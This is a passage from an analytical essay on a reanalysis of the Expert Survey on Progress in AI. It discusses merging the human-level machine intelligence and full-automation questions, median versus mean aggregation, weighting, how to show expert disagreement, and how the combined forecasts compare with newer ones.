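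A proper test would require calculating both combined forecasts for every milestone and scoring them against the same outcomes. In the early year of the five-person example, the median of 5% would get a better Brier score than the mean of 31.6% if such events happened less than about 18% of the time, and a worse score if they happened more often.

Levermore left out the fixed-years answers because their earliest date was still years away. That date, ten years after the 2016 survey, passed in 2026, so researchers can now score these answers too, without fitting any curves. The test would still be small, because progress on many milestones depends on the same advances in AI, and it would cover only the first ten years of forecasts that run to 2100 and beyond.

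## Should the tasks and occupations questions share one headline?

A single headline for both questions is a reasonable summary of what the researchers said, as long as the separate results stay available. Merging the questions moves the survey's best-known date more than any other change does. The 50% date is 2047 for the tasks question alone and 2073 for the two together.

Adamczewski sets his combined forecast beside the two original ones:

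| | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both questions, new method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |
| HLMI (tasks), original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL (occupations), original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |

The table gives 2110 as the 50% date for FAOL, but the survey paper gives 2116. Adamczewski uses 2116 elsewhere in his text and doesn't explain the difference. The difference in probability is small, because the FAOL curve rises by only about half a percentage point a year around then.

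### What merging does to the dates

The top row differs from the other two because Adamczewski merged the questions, took the median instead of the mean, and used flexible curves instead of gamma curves. The choice of curve hardly matters, and a rough calculation can separate the effects of the other two changes.

If an analyst kept the original method and averaged the HLMI and FAOL curves, the result would be about 36% in 2051 (about 52% for HLMI and 20% for FAOL) and 65% in 2110 (80% and 50%). The averaged curve would cross 50% probably in the 2070s, so merging alone would delay the 2047 HLMI date by more than two decades. Adamczewski also notes that his method and the original one give very similar 50% dates when he keeps the questions separate.

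Using the median instead of the average makes more difference at the two ends of the curve. The averaged curve would reach 20% by about 2037, eleven years before Adamczewski's does. It would reach 80% well after 2110, while his does so in 2103. Because the median gives a more concentrated forecast, his 80% date is earlier than the original one for HLMI alone, even though he added hundreds of people who expect automation later.

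### The case for a single headline

The definitions of HLMI and FAOL are nearly the same, and where they differ, FAOL should come first. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every occupation too. Grace and colleagues write that achieving HLMI seems either to imply that FAOL has already happened or to suggest that it is close. The surveyed researchers nevertheless predicted that FAOL would come 69 years after HLMI.

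This gap already appears in the raw answers. In the fixed-probabilities framing, at least 85% of respondents answered 50 years or less for a 50% chance of HLMI, while the median answer for FAOL was 70 years.

Adamczewski also argues on practical grounds that most people will remember only one number from the survey, whatever its authors publish, and that if there are two, readers can choose the one that fits what they already believe. He checked the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2024 preprint. Of the seven that gave a date for HLMI or FAOL, six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both.

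Seven articles is a small sample, but the pattern is unlikely to be chance. If each of the six that gave only one date had been equally likely to give either, the chance of all six giving HLMI would have been 1 in 64. The count doesn't show why the writers chose HLMI. Some may have wanted an early date, but others may have used HLMI because it comes first in the paper's abstract or sounds closer to their subject.

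The habit continued after the journal version came out in October 2025. Its abstract gave both dates, but the news site PYMNTS covered it under the headline *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*. The April 2026 review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* also uses 2047 and mentions the 69-year gap only as an example of a framing effect. The same passage describes HLMI as the ability to do most human professions as well as a typical human, a much lower bar than the survey's.

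Adamczewski also argues that anyone who objects to merging answers to different framings should object to a merge that the Expert Survey on Progress in AI already makes. It combines the fixed-years answers, which put a 50% chance of HLMI 34 years away, with the fixed-probabilities answers, which put it 17 years away.

Those framings affect the answers substantially, even for a single familiar job. For retail salespeople, the median respondent in the fixed-years framing gave a 50% chance of automation by 2043. In the fixed-probabilities framing, about 85% of respondents thought the chance would reach 50% by then.

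The comparison is limited, though, because HLMI and FAOL have different definitions and the survey led up to them differently. The fixed-years and fixed-probabilities questions, by contrast, are about exactly the same event and differ only in which number the respondent fills in.

### Are they really the same question?

Grace and colleagues suggest two possible causes of the gap besides the definitions. Only the HLMI group was told to assume that science would continue undisrupted, and the FAOL group answered questions about particular occupations before the FAOL question.

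The instruction about disruption probably explains little of the gap. In the fixed-years framing, the mean chance within 20 years was 34.7% for HLMI and 12.3% for FAOL. If both groups had the same expectations for undisturbed science, and the FAOL group was also allowing for a war or some other disaster that would prevent automation, the FAOL group would need to expect about a 65% chance of such a disaster within 20 years to produce this gap, and few people are that pessimistic.

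The occupation questions that came before the FAOL question could matter more. Someone who has just named a job that would be among the last to be automated will probably give a later date for all jobs. People answering the HLMI question had no such reminder. If the occupation questions had this effect, the FAOL answers may be more careful, since FAOL can't happen before the last occupation becomes automatable. But the questions may also have made people focus too much on one unusually difficult job and give dates that were too late.

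A third estimate from the survey is closer to the HLMI forecast than to the FAOL forecast. Respondents estimated how far their own area had come toward human-level performance since they started working in it. These answers can be extrapolated at a constant pace, so if half of the progress took ten years, the other half would take ten more. The median projection was 19 years, compared with 24 for HLMI and 93 for FAOL. This is weak support for the HLMI forecast, because each answer covers only one area of AI and the calculation ignores any acceleration.

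One of the people behind AISafety.info, a website that answers common questions about AI risk, suggested another reason to prefer HLMI, but wasn't sure it was the right interpretation. Respondents may have expected full automation of labor to take longer because of obstacles unrelated to AI's capabilities. If so, the HLMI date is closer to what most people mean by "human-level AI." The survey told respondents to consider feasibility and not adoption, which should have excluded obstacles such as regulation or customers' reluctance. But respondents may find it harder to ignore such obstacles when picturing real jobs.

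An experiment could narrow down the explanations by giving the instruction about disruption to a random half of the FAOL group, and asking another random half about FAOL before the individual occupations. If the gap shrank, merging would be easier to justify. If it didn't, that would suggest respondents see a difference between tasks and occupations that the definitions don't capture.

For now, the combined forecast is best understood as a summary of how researchers answer when asked about full automation in two different ways. It is not clearly a better estimate of when either event will happen. Adamczewski rates the impact of merging on how people understand the results as "high" and his confidence that merging is an improvement as "moderate." He also thinks the separate results should remain available.

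### How much should each question count?

Merging requires a decision about weights, since 1,714 people answered the HLMI question and only 774 answered the FAOL question. Adamczewski gives the two questions equal weight by drawing answers at random from the FAOL group, using some more than once, until he has as many as in the HLMI group. Each FAOL answer therefore counts about 2.2 times on average. He then pools the two groups and takes the median as usual.

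If every person counted equally instead, HLMI would have 69% of the weight. The averaged curve from the earlier calculation would be at about 42% in 2051 instead of 36%, and would reach 50% roughly a decade sooner. But the survey's design determined how many people got each question, so the numbers of answers don't show which question is better. Weighting the two questions equally is the natural choice for someone with no view about which is better. Someone who does have a view could defend almost any date between 2047 and 2116.

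Merging also changes who the "median expert" is. In the fixed-years framing, the median chance within 20 years was 30% among people asked about HLMI and 2% among those asked about FAOL. The combined figure of 20% by 2048 is between the two and isn't typical of either group.

### Showing how much the experts disagree

The change Adamczewski is most confident about is using shading around his curve to show the middle half of the forecasts, which doesn't move the dates. That range is already wide for 2048, at 1% to 60%, and for 2103 it runs from 25% to 100%.

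The original charts instead showed a 95% bootstrap confidence interval. A computer draws many new samples from the actual respondents, each the same size as the original sample and with repeats allowed, and recalculates the average curve for each one. The band covers the middle 95% of these averages.

Suppose half of 1,714 respondents give an event no chance and the other half are certain it will happen. The bootstrap interval for the average would run only from about 48% to 52%, although nobody gave a forecast near that range. Adamczewski says the earlier authors interpreted the interval correctly, but he worries that casual readers might not.

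He also tried shading the central 70%, 80% and 95% of forecasts. The 95% range covered almost the entire chart, so he settled on 50% as the widest range that was visually informative. This is sensible for a chart, but half the respondents are outside the shaded area. In the raw fixed-years answers, at least 15% of people gave HLMI no chance within ten years and at least 15% gave it a 50% chance or more.

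Some of the width also comes from the questions. A combined range includes the gap between HLMI and FAOL and the gap between fixed years and fixed probabilities, so it would be wide even if the respondents within each group agreed closely. Adamczewski rates the impact of showing the range as "high" and his confidence in it as "very high." That confidence seems justified, because a reader who sees only the average can't tell that a quarter of the forecasts are at 1% or below.

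### Two dates instead of one

Adamczewski advises against summarizing the survey by the year in which the chance reaches 50%. A single year hides how uncertain the forecast is, so he recommends giving the 20% and 80% dates. His full version also gives the range of the middle half of experts' forecasts for each date. His shortest version is that experts think full automation is most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103. He adds that 2050 and 2100 would work just as well.

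The shortest version leaves out the probabilities, so a reader could easily take 2048 as the earliest plausible date. The forecast gives a 20% chance that automation becomes feasible before then. Someone who saw the old headline of "50% by 2047" and then "20% by 2048" might also conclude that the experts had changed their minds, but both figures come from the same 2023 answers.

One reader found the full version "completely inscrutable" and didn't know what a "middle half" or a "central half" was. Adamczewski uses both terms for the same thing. It would be clearer to replace them with what he already says in brackets, that a quarter of experts gave less than a 1% chance by 2048 and another quarter gave more than 60%.

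At least a quarter of respondents seemed certain of automation by 2103, which made another reader doubt that they were really experts. Some respondents did enter 100% themselves, but for many others the near-certainty comes from the curve that Adamczewski drew beyond their last answer. The fixed-years framing didn't ask about any date after 2063 for HLMI or 2073 for FAOL, and the fixed-probabilities framing didn't ask about any probability above 90%.

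### Who has adopted the combined forecast?

In January 2025, Vasco Grilo brought the reanalysis to a wider audience by posting long extracts on two online forums. *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?* (Grilo, 2025) presented the result as a correction to the usual reports. The title is right about the 2047 date and the early part of the forecast, but wrong about the later part, where the combined 80% date is seven years earlier than the original HLMI date. The combined forecast is also much earlier than the FAOL forecast, which the survey team had published all along.

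AISafety.info changed its article after a reader complained that it gave only the 2047 date. The reader pointed out that the article told people human-level AI would probably arrive in their lifetimes, and that most of them would not be alive in 2116. The revised article, *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?*, gives both dates and adds that the median is 2073 if the questions are treated as two phrasings of the same one. It describes the choice fairly, though it uses the single 50% date that Adamczewski wanted people to avoid. It still says that experts on the whole expect human-level AI within the reader's lifetime.

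AI Impacts recommended the report to anyone interested in how to collect and present experts' estimates. The 2024 round would be the first chance to see whether AI Impacts adopts the combined headline as well as the code. *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025) asked for more recent data in July 2025, and Grace replied that the 2024 results should be out soon. She still described them as "coming soon" in the AI Impacts FAQ on 31 October 2025, and a reader later left a comment to remind her.

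### What newer forecasts show

All of these dates come from answers given in October 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts from a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists surveyed in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters, people with strong records at predicting events, gave a median date of 2047.

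Multiplying the experts' figures by 80% gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The 20% date is nine years earlier than in Adamczewski's combined forecast, but the panel was forecasting an easier target. Its definition of AGI covers only non-physical work, requires the system to handle 90% of the useful tasks in each occupation, and allows it to cost up to five times as much as a person. ESPAI's definitions include physical work and require machines to be cheaper than people.

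Recent experience suggests that the dates experts gave in 2023 may be too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress and found that AI experts had underestimated it, though they did better than superforecasters and the public. But these were short-range forecasts, and an analyst can't work out from an error of a year or two about the near future how far to move a date like 2073.
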